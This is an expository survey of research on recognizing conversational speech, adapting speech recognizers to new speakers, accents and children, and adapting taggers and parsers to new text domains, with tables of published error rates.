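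Testing recognizers on the same speech shows which one is better, but not why conversation is so much harder to recognize than newspaper text read aloud. The two differ in words, speakers and recording conditions, any of which could contribute.

### The same words spoken three ways

Mitch Weintraub and colleagues at SRI kept all of these constant. They recorded Switchboard-like telephone conversations and transcribed them. The same speakers then read the transcripts aloud once and acted them out once as if in conversation. In *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode*, Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues report word error rates of 52.6 percent for the conversations, 37.4 percent for the acted versions and 28.8 percent for the read ones.

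The words and speakers are the same, so vocabulary, word order and accent can't explain the 24-point difference between conversation and reading, and the cause must be the manner of speaking. Acting the transcript reproduced only about a third of the difference, so people who try to sound spontaneous still speak more clearly than they do in real conversation.

Wording can still increase the errors that unclear speech causes. A recognizer may get a word right when the sound is clear, even if its language model gives that word a low probability, but it probably won't if the speaker mumbles.

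The remaining 28.8 percent is about three times the error rate on dictation, although these sentences were also read aloud. The telephone line is one possible cause. Conversation also uses shorter words, which give the recognizer less sound to work with. The language model was also weak, since Zeppenfeld and colleagues' 2 million words of Switchboard transcripts contained only about 60 percent of the trigrams in new conversations. Separating the effects of these causes would require further recordings, such as the same transcripts read into a good microphone.

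SRI's earlier experiment, by Butzberger and colleagues, had given a different result. People who had made up 241 travel questions later read their own questions aloud. The recognizer had no grammar, so only the sound could affect its choices. Its error rate was 33 percent on the read versions and 43 percent on the spontaneous ones. But it was 32 percent on the 144 spontaneous questions without hesitations or other disfluencies, and 56 percent on the rest. Fluent spontaneous speech was apparently no harder to recognize than read speech, although the 33 percent covers all the read questions, not just the matching 144.

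The experiments may disagree because the speakers were talking to different kinds of listener. The travellers were talking to a computer, and some pronounced words with exaggerated care after it misrecognized their words. People have less reason to do that when talking to another person on the telephone.

Weintraub's three figures also can't show whether conversational speech contains less information or only differs from what a recognizer has learned. Butzberger and colleagues tested this for travel questions by changing the training recordings. Training on 7,932 read questions gave an error rate of 15.2 percent on spontaneous ones, and adding 8,190 other read sentences lowered it only to 14.6 percent. Training on 6,745 spontaneous questions gave 10.2 percent. Mismatch in speaking style thus caused about a third of the errors made by the recognizer trained on read questions. For example,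 "for" and "four" sound the same in careful reading, but in ordinary talk "for" becomes "fer", and the recognizer trained on spontaneous speech almost never made errors of this kind.

### What changes when people talk

Speakers shorten and merge sounds. Ostendorf and colleagues note that a speaker may pronounce the first syllable of "because" with a full vowel or a weak one, or drop the syllable. "Going to" can become "gonna" before a verb, as in "going to leave", but not before a noun, as in "going to Dallas". Small grammatical words sometimes last only a few milliseconds and may fill a single frame, which is too short for the three HMM states of even one speech sound.

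Clarity also varies within a conversation. Speakers tend to say the first phrase on a new topic clearly, and are more likely to mumble words at the end of a topic or things both people already know. Speaking rate can change within a sentence. *Rate-dependent Acoustic Modeling for Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech Recognition* proposes separate acoustic models for fast and slow speech, which the recognizer can switch between at each word.

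Ellis (2005), in *Transforming Spontaneous to Read Speech*, compared matching read and spontaneous recordings from SRI. The peaks of the spectrum moved over a narrower range in the spontaneous versions, as they would if speakers moved their mouths less. But this effect was much smaller than the differences between speakers.

False starts also cause trouble for the language model. In "I uh, I try to get maybe just one or two", from a Switchboard call, a trigram model has to predict "try" from "uh I", a sequence that will not appear in newspaper training text.

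### Adding pronunciations to the dictionary

If people say "because" in three ways, a recognizer's pronunciation dictionary can list all three. Zeppenfeld and colleagues added such variants to the dictionary of Janus, a recognizer from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Karlsruhe, by applying a small set of rules to every word. The dictionary grew to an average of 1.8 pronunciations per word.

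One of the rules replaces a "t" or "d" between certain vowels with a quick tap of the tongue. The resulting entry for "writer" helps when someone says the word with a tap, but it is identical to the one for "rider". Shortened forms of common words cause the same problem more often. For example, "and" without its "d" sounds close to both "an" and "in".

The gains were small for this reason. Adding the variants lowered Janus's error rate from 39.0 to 38.4 percent, and giving each variant a probability lowered it further to 37.6. When researchers added variants for the 100 most frequent words to a second recognizer, built with the HTK software, its error rate rose from 47.0 to 47.5 percent. Adding probabilities lowered it only to 47.1.

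Ostendorf and colleagues proposed letting these probabilities change from word to word. Their model assumes a hidden "speaking mode", such as careful or sloppy, which the program guesses from cues such as speaking rate, loudness and the neighbouring words:

P(pronunciation | word, cues) = Σ P(pronunciation | word, mode) × P(mode | cues)

The sum is over all the modes. In fast, quiet speech the shortened "and" becomes more probable, and in careful speech it is too improbable to be a serious alternative to "an". The evidence that this helped is weak. Zeppenfeld and colleagues attribute a drop in error rate from 39.0 to 37.6 percent to mode-dependent rules, but Ostendorf and colleagues give the same two figures for fixed probabilities without modes. ISIP lists a drop from 54.8 to 53.7 percent for the method.

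These gains are far smaller than the 24-point difference between speaking styles in Weintraub's experiment. This may be partly because the acoustic models had already been trained on Switchboard. If speakers often weaken the first vowel of "because", the model for that vowel will have been trained on many weakened examples, whatever pronunciation the dictionary lists. Many sounds are also only partly reduced, and a dictionary can't list a sound that is halfway between two others.

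### People on the same recordings

A high error rate would matter less as a criticism of recognizers if people also failed to understand the recordings. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the lowest published error rates for both:

| Material | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Naval commands | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Business news, close-talking microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% |
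| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% |
| Newspaper sentences with car noise, 10 dB | 1% | 12.8% |
| Switchboard conversations | 4% | 43% |

The digit figures count strings with any error, and the others count word errors. Conversation had by far the largest gap between machines and people in percentage points. It also had the smallest ratio in the table, because people too made about ten times as many errors on conversations as on well-recorded business news. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in the speech itself.

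The machine column overstates machine performance, since each figure comes from the best recognizer for that task and no single system did so well on all of them. The human figures were also obtained in different ways. The one for naval commands comes from a single listener, and those for business news come from a majority vote among three. Lippmann got the 4 percent for Switchboard from a personal communication about how accurately people had transcribed about 14,000 words.

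People recognized words more accurately than machines even when meaning could not help them. Listeners misheard 2 percent of the words inserted into nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", while a recognizer with a similar vocabulary and no grammar got 17 percent of its words wrong.

### Matching the transcribers

Switchboard error rates fell slowly in the 1990s, then quickly once systems used neural networks for the acoustic model and much of the language model. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported a rate of 14 percent a few years earlier, then 8.0, 6.6 and 5.8 percent. The 5.8 percent result came from Microsoft, where Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, also made a new measurement of human performance. They added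 NIST's test recordings from 2000, without comment, to the recordings that a commercial firm transcribed for Microsoft every week. Saon and colleagues, at IBM, repeated the measurement with selected transcribers, who listened to each recording three or four times before a senior colleague checked their work.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recognizer | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
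| IBM's recognizer | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The recognizers had matched professional transcribers doing routine work, but not those working carefully. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) found that the most frequent human and machine errors largely overlapped, except that the machine tended to confuse "uh", a hesitation, with "uh-huh", a sign of agreement. Very small differences between human and machine error rates mean little because people also wrote the reference transcripts, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out.

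Domain shift explains much of the difference between the Switchboard and CallHome error rates. Thirty-six of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training data. IBM trained its recognizer on almost 2,000 hours of Switchboard-like calls and only 15 hours of CallHome. Its error rate was 87 percent higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the best transcriber's was 33 percent higher. If the transcriber's increase reflects how much harder the CallHome recordings are, most of the recognizer's increase came from the mismatch between training and test data.

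### Other conversations in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognizers still make more errors on spontaneous speech than on read speech. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, report that the best system on a public leaderboard has error rates of about 2 percent on read speech and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech. The test sets contain different words, so this comparison is less controlled than Weintraub's.

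Error rates also vary widely between speakers, which an average can hide. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, tested a version of OpenAI's Whisper recognizer on conversations with thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recordings came from a quiet room, and each sample contained only one voice. The error rate averaged 9.9 percent and ranged from 3 to 32 percent, with nine of the men between 6 and 8.5 percent. These figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting the recognizer's own output.

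Neither speed nor hesitation alone explained the differences in error rate. The recognizer transcribed 93 percent of "uh" and "um" correctly, but at most 56 percent of broken-off and repeated words. The speaker with the highest error rate produced many of these, spoke fast and articulated loosely. The speaker with the lowest error rate spoke nearly as fast (5.7 syllables per second, compared with 6.0) but pronounced his words precisely.

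Recognizers still make many more errors on less favourable recordings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports error rates still above about 20 percent on a long-established test of office meetings, counting words credited to the wrong speaker as errors. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a recognizer got 32 percent of the words wrong in police body-camera recordings, though the sample had only 484 words. Noise, movement and overlapping speech also affected those recordings, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of casual speech.

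## Trials of speaker adaptation for new voices, accents and children

SRI's experiments kept the speakers the same and changed how they talked. In everyday use, a recognizer also has to handle voices that are missing from its training recordings. A speaker-dependent recognizer is trained on one person's speech for that person's use, while a speaker-independent one is trained on many people's speech and has to work for anyone. Speaker adaptation is a compromise that starts from the speaker-independent model and adjusts it with a little speech from the new user.

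### The cost of an unfamiliar voice

Huang, in *A Study on Speaker-Adaptive Speech Recognition*, measured this cost on the naval sentences of Resource Management. The speaker-independent version of SPHINX had learned from 3,990 sentences by about 100 people. The speaker-dependent versions started from the same models and then learned from 600 or 2,400 sentences by one person. These are the word error rates for two women and two men:

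| Speaker | Speaker-independent | 600 own sentences | 2,400 own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJW (woman) | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| JRM (woman) | 5.8% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| JLS (man) | 4.8% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| LPN (man) | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Average | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Huang and Lee (1993) explain in *On speaker-independent, speaker-dependent, and speaker-adaptive speech recognition* that the average of 4.3 percent already included the benefit of separate models for men and women. With 600 of her own sentences, JRM's errors fell by 60 percent, but JLS's fell by only 8 percent, so most of his errors probably had a cause other than an unfamiliar voice.

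Training on many voices had removed most of the difficulty of recognizing new speakers before any adaptation. When Huang tested a model trained on one speaker's voice on other speakers, the error rate was 41.9 percent.

The loss is larger when a whole group is missing from the training data. Wang, Schultz and Waibel, in *Comparison of Acoustic Model Adaptation Techniques on Non-Native Speech*, trained a recognizer on 34 hours of native English conversations about scheduling appointments. Its error rate was 16.2 percent on native speakers and 49.3 percent on Germans speaking English. The Germans' wording was more predictable (perplexity 211, against 323 for the native speakers), which should have made their speech easier to recognize. Their accent is the most likely reason for the extra errors, though hesitant speech may have contributed.

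Potamianos and Narayanan reported in *Robust recognition of children's speech* that error rates for children were two to five times those for adults, and that models trained on adults performed worse the younger the child was. Wilpon and Jacobsen (1996) studied the age limits of recognition and found that the lower limit was gradual for girls, which they attributed to the slow growth of the vocal tract (the passage from the vocal cords to the lips). The upper limit, in old age, was very gradual for both sexes.

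### Maximum a posteriori adaptation

The acoustic model describes speech sounds by Gaussian distributions, and the obvious way to adapt it is to move their means towards the new speaker's frames. But an average of only a few frames is unreliable. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation therefore combines the new frames with the old mean. In the formula that Gauvain and Lee, in *MAP Estimation of Continuous Density HMM*, derive, the new mean is

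(τ × old mean + sum of the new frames) / (τ + number of new frames)

The constant τ sets how many frames the old mean counts as. If τ is 10, the old mean of some feature is 0, and the new speaker's frames average 3, then the adapted mean is 15/15 = 1.0 after five frames and 270/100 = 2.7 after 90. With more frames, it approaches 3, the value that training on this speaker alone would give.

Gauvain and Lee tried the method on twelve speakers reading naval sentences, and compared it with training a new model on the same speech from scratch:

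| Speech from the new speaker | Trained on that speech alone | MAP adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9% |
| 2 minutes | 31.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 minutes | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| 30 minutes | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Starting from the general model helped a great deal with two minutes of the new speaker's speech, but made almost no difference with thirty. Two minutes of adaptation cut errors by 51 percent for women and 22 percent for men, perhaps because the general model suited men better. Starting from separate male and female models lowered the error rate to 11.5 percent before adaptation and 7.5 percent after two minutes.

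MAP adaptation moves only the Gaussians for which it has frames, so a short sample of speech can leave much of the model unchanged. A recognizer that models sounds according to their neighbours may have 1,778 HMM states, but 11 seconds of speech supply only 1,100 frames. Even if every frame belonged to a different state, more than a third of the states would not change.

### Maximum likelihood linear regression

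Leggetter and Woodland (1995), in *Maximum likelihood linear regression for speaker adaptation*, avoided this weakness by moving many means together:

new mean = A × old mean + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) chooses the A and b that make the new speaker's frames most probable under the adapted model. With 39 features per frame, A contains 39 × 39 = 1,521 numbers and b contains 39, for a total of 1,560. By comparison, the means in Leggetter and Woodland's recognizer contained more than 400,000 numbers.

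With a single feature, A is one number. Suppose two sounds have old means of 2 and 4, and the new speaker's frames for them average 4 and 7. Then A = 1.5 and b = 1 fit both sounds. The mean of a third sound, which the speaker has not yet uttered, moves from 6 to 1.5 × 6 + 1 = 10. MAP adaptation would leave it at 6. The gain depends on the speaker's other sounds differing from the average voice in the same way.

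When there is more speech, the program can group similar sounds and give each group its own transform. Leggetter and Woodland also tested on twelve speakers and naval sentences:

| Sentences from the new speaker | Transforms | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 15 | 1 | 3.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 40 | 15 | 2.7% |
| 600 | Full retraining on the speaker | 1.8% |

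Adaptation first improved recognition with three sentences, about 11 seconds of speech. A single transform stopped improving after about 15 sentences, and larger gains needed both more speech and more transforms. Using too many transforms for the amount of speech made the estimates unreliable.

A simpler transform scales and shifts each feature separately, so it needs only 78 numbers. Three hundred of these contain as many numbers as 15 full transforms, but the error rate was 3.2 percent with the simpler transforms, compared with 2.7 percent with the full ones. The difference between two voices evidently involves all the features together, which would fit a difference in vocal tract length, because each number in the cepstrum depends on the whole spectrum.

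These results used correct transcripts of the adaptation sentences. When the program adapted to the recognizer's own output instead, 40 sentences still cut errors by 32 percent, compared with 37 percent for correct transcripts. Most of the output was correct, and a few mislabelled frames have little effect on a transform that many sounds share.

### Vocal tract length normalization

The vocal tract is about 13 centimetres long in some women and over 18 in some men. Its resonances, the peaks of the spectrum that distinguish one vowel from another, rise in frequency as the tract gets shorter. In a speaker whose vocal tract is 10 percent shorter than average, a resonance normally at 1,000 Hz is at about 1,110 Hz. Multiplying all this speaker's frequencies by 0.9 moves the resonance back to about 1,000 Hz.

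Vocal tract length normalization searches for the scale factor that best fits a speaker's speech. *Experiments in Speaker Normalisation and Adaptation for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, by Pye and Woodland, describes a version in which a first recognition pass produces a rough transcript. The program then analyses the same speech with 13 scale factors, from 0.88 to 1.12 in steps of 0.02, keeps the one under which the transcript fits the sound best, and recognizes the rescaled speech. It also rescales the speech of every speaker in the training data, so the model no longer has to cover the whole range of vocal tract lengths.

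Pye and Woodland tested this alone and in combination with MLLR on several collections of read sentences:

| Test | Neither | Vocal tract normalization | MLLR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings, 14 hours of training speech | 13.6% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Unfamiliar microphones, 14 hours of training speech | 13.9% | 11.8% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited vocabulary, 66 hours of training speech | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

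The gains were nearly additive, which surprised Pye and Woodland. Acero and Stern had reduced SPHINX's errors by 10 percent with an earlier form of frequency scaling, described in *Robust Speech Recognition by Normalization of the Acoustic Space*.

The benefit is modest here because the training data already included men and women of many sizes. It can be larger when the training data lacks some of these speakers. Ellis used recordings of women to test a recognizer trained only on men. The recognizer misidentified 57.9 percent of speech sounds before normalization and 48.5 percent after.

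Pye and Woodland also prepared a recognizer for MLLR by fitting a transform to every training speaker, so the shared model had to represent less of the variation between people. After adaptation with 40 sentences, this preparation cut errors by another 6 percent on average.

### Seconds or minutes of speech

How much speech a system can collect for adaptation depends on its use. Renals points out in *Speaker Adaptation* that a dictation program can ask a new user to read sentences before starting, but a spoken dialogue system has to adapt while the caller is talking.

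When only a few seconds of a new speaker's speech are available, it is safest to adapt the recognizer by estimating a single number. Burnett and Fanty (1996) trained a digit recognizer on adult speech and tested it on children. For each child, the program used one spoken digit to choose an offset by which to shift the frequency scale. This reduced the word error rate on the children's other digits from 9.6 to 4.2 percent, and using seven digits to choose the offset reduced it further.

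MLLR becomes worthwhile with about ten seconds of speech from the new speaker. With around two minutes, it is hard to tell from separate trials whether MLLR or MAP is better. Gauvain and Lee cut errors by 37 percent using MAP with two minutes of speech, and Leggetter and Woodland achieved the same reduction using MLLR with 40 sentences. But Gauvain and Lee used a simpler recognizer that ignored neighbouring sounds, so each of its models received more frames, which favours MAP.

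Wang and colleagues compared MAP and MLLR on German-accented English, using between 7 and 52 minutes of adaptation speech. MAP did better when there was enough adaptation speech. They adapted to a group of speakers instead of one person, and the same number of minutes helped more when it came from more people, evidently because many speakers represent the accent better than one.

With plenty of speech, adaptation can also match or beat a system trained for a single speaker. Huang's method, which adjusted both the template sounds and the HMM probabilities, had an error rate of 3.1 percent with 40 sentences and 2.4 percent with 600. The rate was 2.6 percent for the best speaker-dependent system trained on 600 sentences.

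### Why accents resist adaptation

An accent can change which sound a speaker uses in a word, as well as how each sound is pronounced. In the south-east of England, "bath" has the long vowel of "father", but in Lancashire and Yorkshire it usually has the short vowel of "cat". If a recognizer's dictionary lists the southern pronunciation and a Yorkshire speaker says "bath", the adaptation program treats the vowel's frames as examples of the long vowel and moves the long vowel's mean towards the short one. This may help with the next "bath", but it harms recognition of "father", which the same speaker still says with a long vowel, and no transform of the sounds can correct one word without affecting the other.

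Humphries, Woodland and Pearce (1996), in *Using accent-specific pronunciation modelling for robust speech recognition*, tested a recognizer trained on speakers from London and the south-east with speakers from Lancashire and Yorkshire. A program learned from phonetic transcriptions of northern speech which sounds changed, and next to which other sounds, then generated a pronunciation dictionary for the accent. The new dictionary reduced errors by almost 20 percent.

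Extra pronunciations had helped much less on Switchboard, probably because a regional accent changes the same sounds more consistently than casual speech does.

In *The use of accent-specific pronunciation dictionaries in acoustic model training*, Humphries and Woodland (1998) retrained an acoustic model on speech in a new accent, which cut errors by 20 percent. Building an accent-specific dictionary for the retraining cut them by a further 15 percent, bringing the total reduction to about a third. *Accent modeling based on pronunciation dictionary adaptation*, by Huang, Chang and colleagues, likewise treated changed sounds and changed pronunciations as separate causes of errors in accented Mandarin.

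Foreign accents add sounds that the speaker's first language lacks. Clarke and Jurafsky, in *Limitations of MLLR Adaptation with Spanish-Accented English*, adapted a recognizer to each of 16 Spanish speakers, using ten utterances and a single MLLR transform. They scored it on individual speech sounds, so that the dictionary and word probabilities could not hide its mistakes. They then repeated the test with half of each speaker's recordings and a separate transform for every sound. The last two columns give the improvement in percentage points:

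| English sounds | Error rate before | Gain with ten utterances | Gain with half the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also found in Spanish | 57.9% | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Not found in Spanish | 66.9% | 1.3 | 9.5 |

More speech helped both groups but did not close the gap between them. With ten utterances, recognition of English "h" and "v" got worse.

Adapting to the recognizer's own output seems to be part of the trouble. That worked for Leggetter and Woodland, whose recognizer started with an error rate of 4.3 percent. Clarke and Jurafsky's recognizer got more than 60 percent of words wrong, partly because its acoustic model was trained on people reading the Wall Street Journal aloud, while the Spanish speakers were having conversations. The dictionary lists English sounds that a Spanish speaker may have replaced with others. In the adaptation speech, the recognizer wrongly inserted non-Spanish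 sounds more often than the rest (8.4 percent against 6.2 percent), so the models of those sounds adapted to the wrong frames. However, Clarke and Jurafsky had not yet run the test on native speakers, and the same sounds might be hard to adapt for anyone.

Wang and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies for German-accented English. They had 52 minutes of accented speech for adaptation or training:

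| Acoustic model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Native English speech only | 49.3% |
| Native English and native German speech | 48.7% |
| Accented speech only | 43.5% |
| Native English and accented speech, pooled | 42.7% |
| Native English model with MAP adaptation | 37.5% |
| Weighted average of native and accented models | 36.0% |
| MAP adaptation with regrouped sound contexts | 35.5% |

Pooling helped little because there was about forty times as much native speech as accented speech. The weighted average corrected this by giving the accented model a weight of 0.56. The last method changed which combinations of neighbouring sounds had their own models, because Germans vary English sounds in context slightly differently from native speakers. Its advantage over the weighted average is too small to mean much. The best method closed only about two fifths of the 33-point gap between German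 and native speakers.

### What a successful remedy proves

As in the microphone experiments, the errors that adaptation removes were due to mismatch, but removing them does not prove where the mismatch came from. The same MLLR transform can correct for a voice, a microphone or background noise, which is why it cut errors by 13 percent on Pye and Woodland's clean recordings and by 40 percent on those from unfamiliar microphones.

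An adaptation method may help by correcting a different mismatch from the one it was designed for. On the recordings from unfamiliar microphones, the scale factors for vocal tract length all tended to compress the frequencies. Twenty speakers are unlikely to have all differed from the average in the same direction, so Pye and Woodland concluded that the scaling was partly compensating for the recording conditions.

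Burnett and Fanty's result is better evidence of what caused the errors. A single frequency offset removed more than half of the errors on children's digits, with the same task and vocabulary as for adults. Because one offset can correct little besides a shift in frequency, such a shift must have been a large part of the problem.

Failed remedies give weaker evidence about the cause of errors than successful ones. Adding native German recordings barely helped Wang and colleagues' recognizer, although it should have helped if Germans simply spoke English words with German sounds. That explanation may still be right, because the researchers may have merged the two sets of sounds in the wrong way.

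### Children's speech then and now

Frequency scaling did not make recognition as accurate for children as for adults. *Automatic speech recognition for children* (1997) reports that scaling combined with a correction to spectral shape improved recognition of children by 25 to 45 percent, and that age-specific acoustic models cut errors by another 10 percent. If a child's error rate starts at five times the adult rate, a 45 percent cut still leaves it at almost three times. Children's timing and pronunciation also vary more than adults', which a single scale factor cannot correct.

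Elenius and Blomberg (2005), in *Adaptation and normalization experiments in speech recognition*, tested strings of digits spoken by children aged four to eight. Adaptation and vocal tract normalization both improved an adult-trained recognizer significantly, but training on children worked better. At least on digits, a recognizer trained on adults and children together did as well on each group as one trained on that group alone. SPHINX, by contrast, had done worse on each of two microphones when trained on both.

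Current recognizers make far fewer errors on children's speech than earlier ones did, but the ratio of child to adult error rates has changed less. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* gives word error rates as low as 5 percent for adults in real-world settings and 11 to 18 percent for children with the same models, which is still two to four times the adult rate.

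## Trials of domain adaptation for text

A speech recognizer can adapt to a new user with a few minutes of that person's speech. The equivalent for a tagger or parser is a small sample of hand-labelled target text, such as 500 sentences with part-of-speech tags. In some trials, researchers gave a system a sample like this along with a large labelled source corpus. In others, they gave it only unlabelled target text, which is easy to collect. The two kinds of trial need separate treatment because a system trained on labelled target text learns the annotators' conventions as well as the language of the domain.

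### Simple uses of a labelled sample

A developer with both source and target corpora can train on the source only, the target only, or the two pooled. The larger corpus can dominate the smaller one when they are pooled, so a fourth option is to give each source example less weight, such as 0.1 if there are ten times as many source examples as target examples. Daumé (2007), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, found such baselines "surprisingly difficult to beat".

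Ciprian Chelba and Alex Acero developed one method that had beaten them. Like the MAP adaptation of speech recognizers, it trains a model on the source text, then trains a second one on the target text with a penalty for moving away from the first model's weights. A weight therefore changes only where the target text supplies enough evidence.

### Feature copying

Many taggers of the 2000s described each word by features, such as "the word is 'monitor'" or "the word starts with a capital", and learned a weight for each combination of feature and tag. They chose the tag with the highest total weight. In Daumé's example, "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the Wall Street Journal and a noun in reviews of computer hardware. A tagger trained on pooled text has to use the same weight for each combination in both sources.

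Feature copying replaces every feature with three versions: general, source and target. If x is the list of a word's original features and 0 is a list of zeros, the new lists are

source text: (x, x, 0)

target text: (x, 0, x)

In the Journal, the general and source versions of "monitor" are switched on. In the hardware reviews, the general and target versions are. An ordinary learning program then trains on all the text at once and might arrive at these weights:

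| Feature and tag | General | Source | Target | Total in the Journal | Total in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "monitor" as a noun | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "the" as a determiner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many learning programs penalize the sum of the squared weights, which favors shared weights for what the domains have in common. A general weight of 1 for "the" adds 1 to the penalty, while separate source and target weights of 1 would add 2. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) applies the same division into shared and domain-specific weights to neural networks.

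Daumé tested the method on tagging, name recognition, restoring capital letters, and marking phrases without working out how they fit together. These are the percentages of wrong labels in some of the tests:

| Test | Source only | Target only | Pooled | Weighted | Feature copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 4.15 | 3.61 |
| Names, Usenet posts | 3.67 | 2.46 | 2.48 | 2.40 | 1.91 |
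| Phrases, telephone conversations | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Phrases, whole Brown Corpus | 6.35 | 5.75 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.65 |
| Phrases, Brown science fiction | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Phrases, Brown humour | 5.78 | 9.13 | 5.71 | 5.19 | 6.30 |

On the biomedical abstracts, pooling the source and target data worked worse than ignoring the Wall Street Journal text, because there were 84 times as many source words as target words. Feature copying had the lowest error rate, or one statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, in 12 of the 20 tests. In the other eight, which each used one section of the Brown Corpus as the target, it had a higher error rate than both pooling and weighting. In five of those eight, it also had a higher error rate than training on the source only.

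In those eight tests, training on the source only also beat training on the target only. Daumé suggests that the domains were too similar for separate features to help, which is plausible because the source text for each section included the other seven. The method also has a drawback that matters most when the source is a good guide to the target. If a word occurs only in the source training text, its general and source versions are always active together, so they end up with equal weights. Only the general version is active in target text, so the tagger uses just half of the weight it learned for the word.

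Ma and Xia (2013), in *Dependency Parser Adaptation with Subtrees from Auto-Parsed Target Domain Data*, tried several methods on the same parser. They had about 39,000 labelled WSJ sentences and a small labelled sample of each target domain: 1,024 sentences of biomedical abstracts and 2,182 of the Brown Corpus. The figures are percentages of words linked to the right head:

| Training | Biomedical abstracts | Brown Corpus |
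|---|---|---|
| Source only | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| Target sample only | 87.0 | 86.6 |
| Pooled | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Feature copying | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Ma and Xia's method | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Full target treebank | 90.5 | 89.9 |

Feature copying improved on pooling for the abstracts, where training on the target sample worked better than training on the source, but not for the Brown Corpus, where the source worked better. This fits Daumé's condition. Ma and Xia's method parses unlabelled target text, counts small pieces of the resulting trees, and gives the parser the frequency of each piece. It worked better when they added this information only to the target examples. The differences between methods were small compared with the effect of the labels. For the abstracts, about a thousand labelled target sentences helped more than 39,000 from a newspaper.

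### Structural correspondence learning

Without labelled target text, a system cannot directly learn what an unfamiliar word does. *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) introduced a method that looks for familiar words that behave in the same way.

Suppose a program has learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using labelled book reviews, and must now judge reviews of kitchen appliances. One book review reads "An excellent, gripping story, and I recommend it," and one kitchen review "An excellent knife, very sharp, and I recommend it." The program has never seen a labelled review that used "sharp" as praise.

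The method first chooses pivot features, which are common in both domains and mean much the same in each, such as "excellent", "recommend" and "disappointed". Next it hides each pivot in turn and trains a predictor to guess from the rest of the review whether the pivot was there. This requires no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. Each predictor gives every other word a weight, as in this made-up example:

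| Word | Predicting "excellent" | Predicting "recommend" | Predicting "disappointed" | Shared dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping (books) | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| tedious (books) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| sharp (kitchen) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| leaks (kitchen) | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |

A real system has thousands of pivots, so the last step uses singular value decomposition to compress the predictors into a few dimensions that preserve most of the differences between words. Here a single dimension, the first two columns minus the third, captures nearly all of these differences. The program adds each review's position on this dimension to its ordinary features and trains on the labelled book reviews. It learns from "gripping" and "tedious" that high values are favourable, and the same weight then works for "sharp" and "leaks".

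Blitzer and colleagues first used the method to adapt a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal to biomedical abstracts. Their pivots were words that occurred more than 50 times in both domains. The unadapted tagger mistagged "signal" in "with normal signal transduction" as an adjective. Elsewhere in the abstracts, "signal" comes before "required", "from" and "for", as do the nouns "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" in the Journal.

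With 100,000 unlabelled sentences from each domain, accuracy rose from 87.9 to 88.9 percent overall and from 68.4 to 72.0 percent on words missing from the labelled text. These words made up about 3,000 of the 13,000 test words, so they account for most of the gain. The method helps less when a familiar word is used differently in the new domain, like "stock" in the anglers' handbook, because the predictors give each feature one weight for both domains.

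In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) then applied an extended version of the method to reviews of different types of product. The extended version chose pivots differently, favouring words that helped show whether a review was positive. A word such as "the" is common in both domains but does not indicate quality. On average, the extended method removed 46 percent of the error caused by moving between product types. If, for example, a program trained on kitchen reviews judged 88 percent of kitchen reviews correctly and one trained on book reviews judged 76 percent of them correctly, the loss would be 12 points, and removing 46 percent of it would raise the 76 to about 81.5.

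The gain in tagging looks small compared with the effect of labelling a few hundred sentences. A tagger trained on 500 labelled biomedical sentences and no Wall Street Journal text tagged 94.5 percent of words correctly. Adding the predictions of a Journal-trained tagger as features raised this to 95.6 percent, or 96.1 percent if that tagger used structural correspondence learning. But part of the labels' advantage came from a difference in tag sets. The biomedical annotators used two tags that do not exist in the Journal treebank, one of them for hyphens, on 1.8 percent of the test words, so a tagger trained only on the Journal could not tag any of those words correctly.

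### Self-training with a reranker

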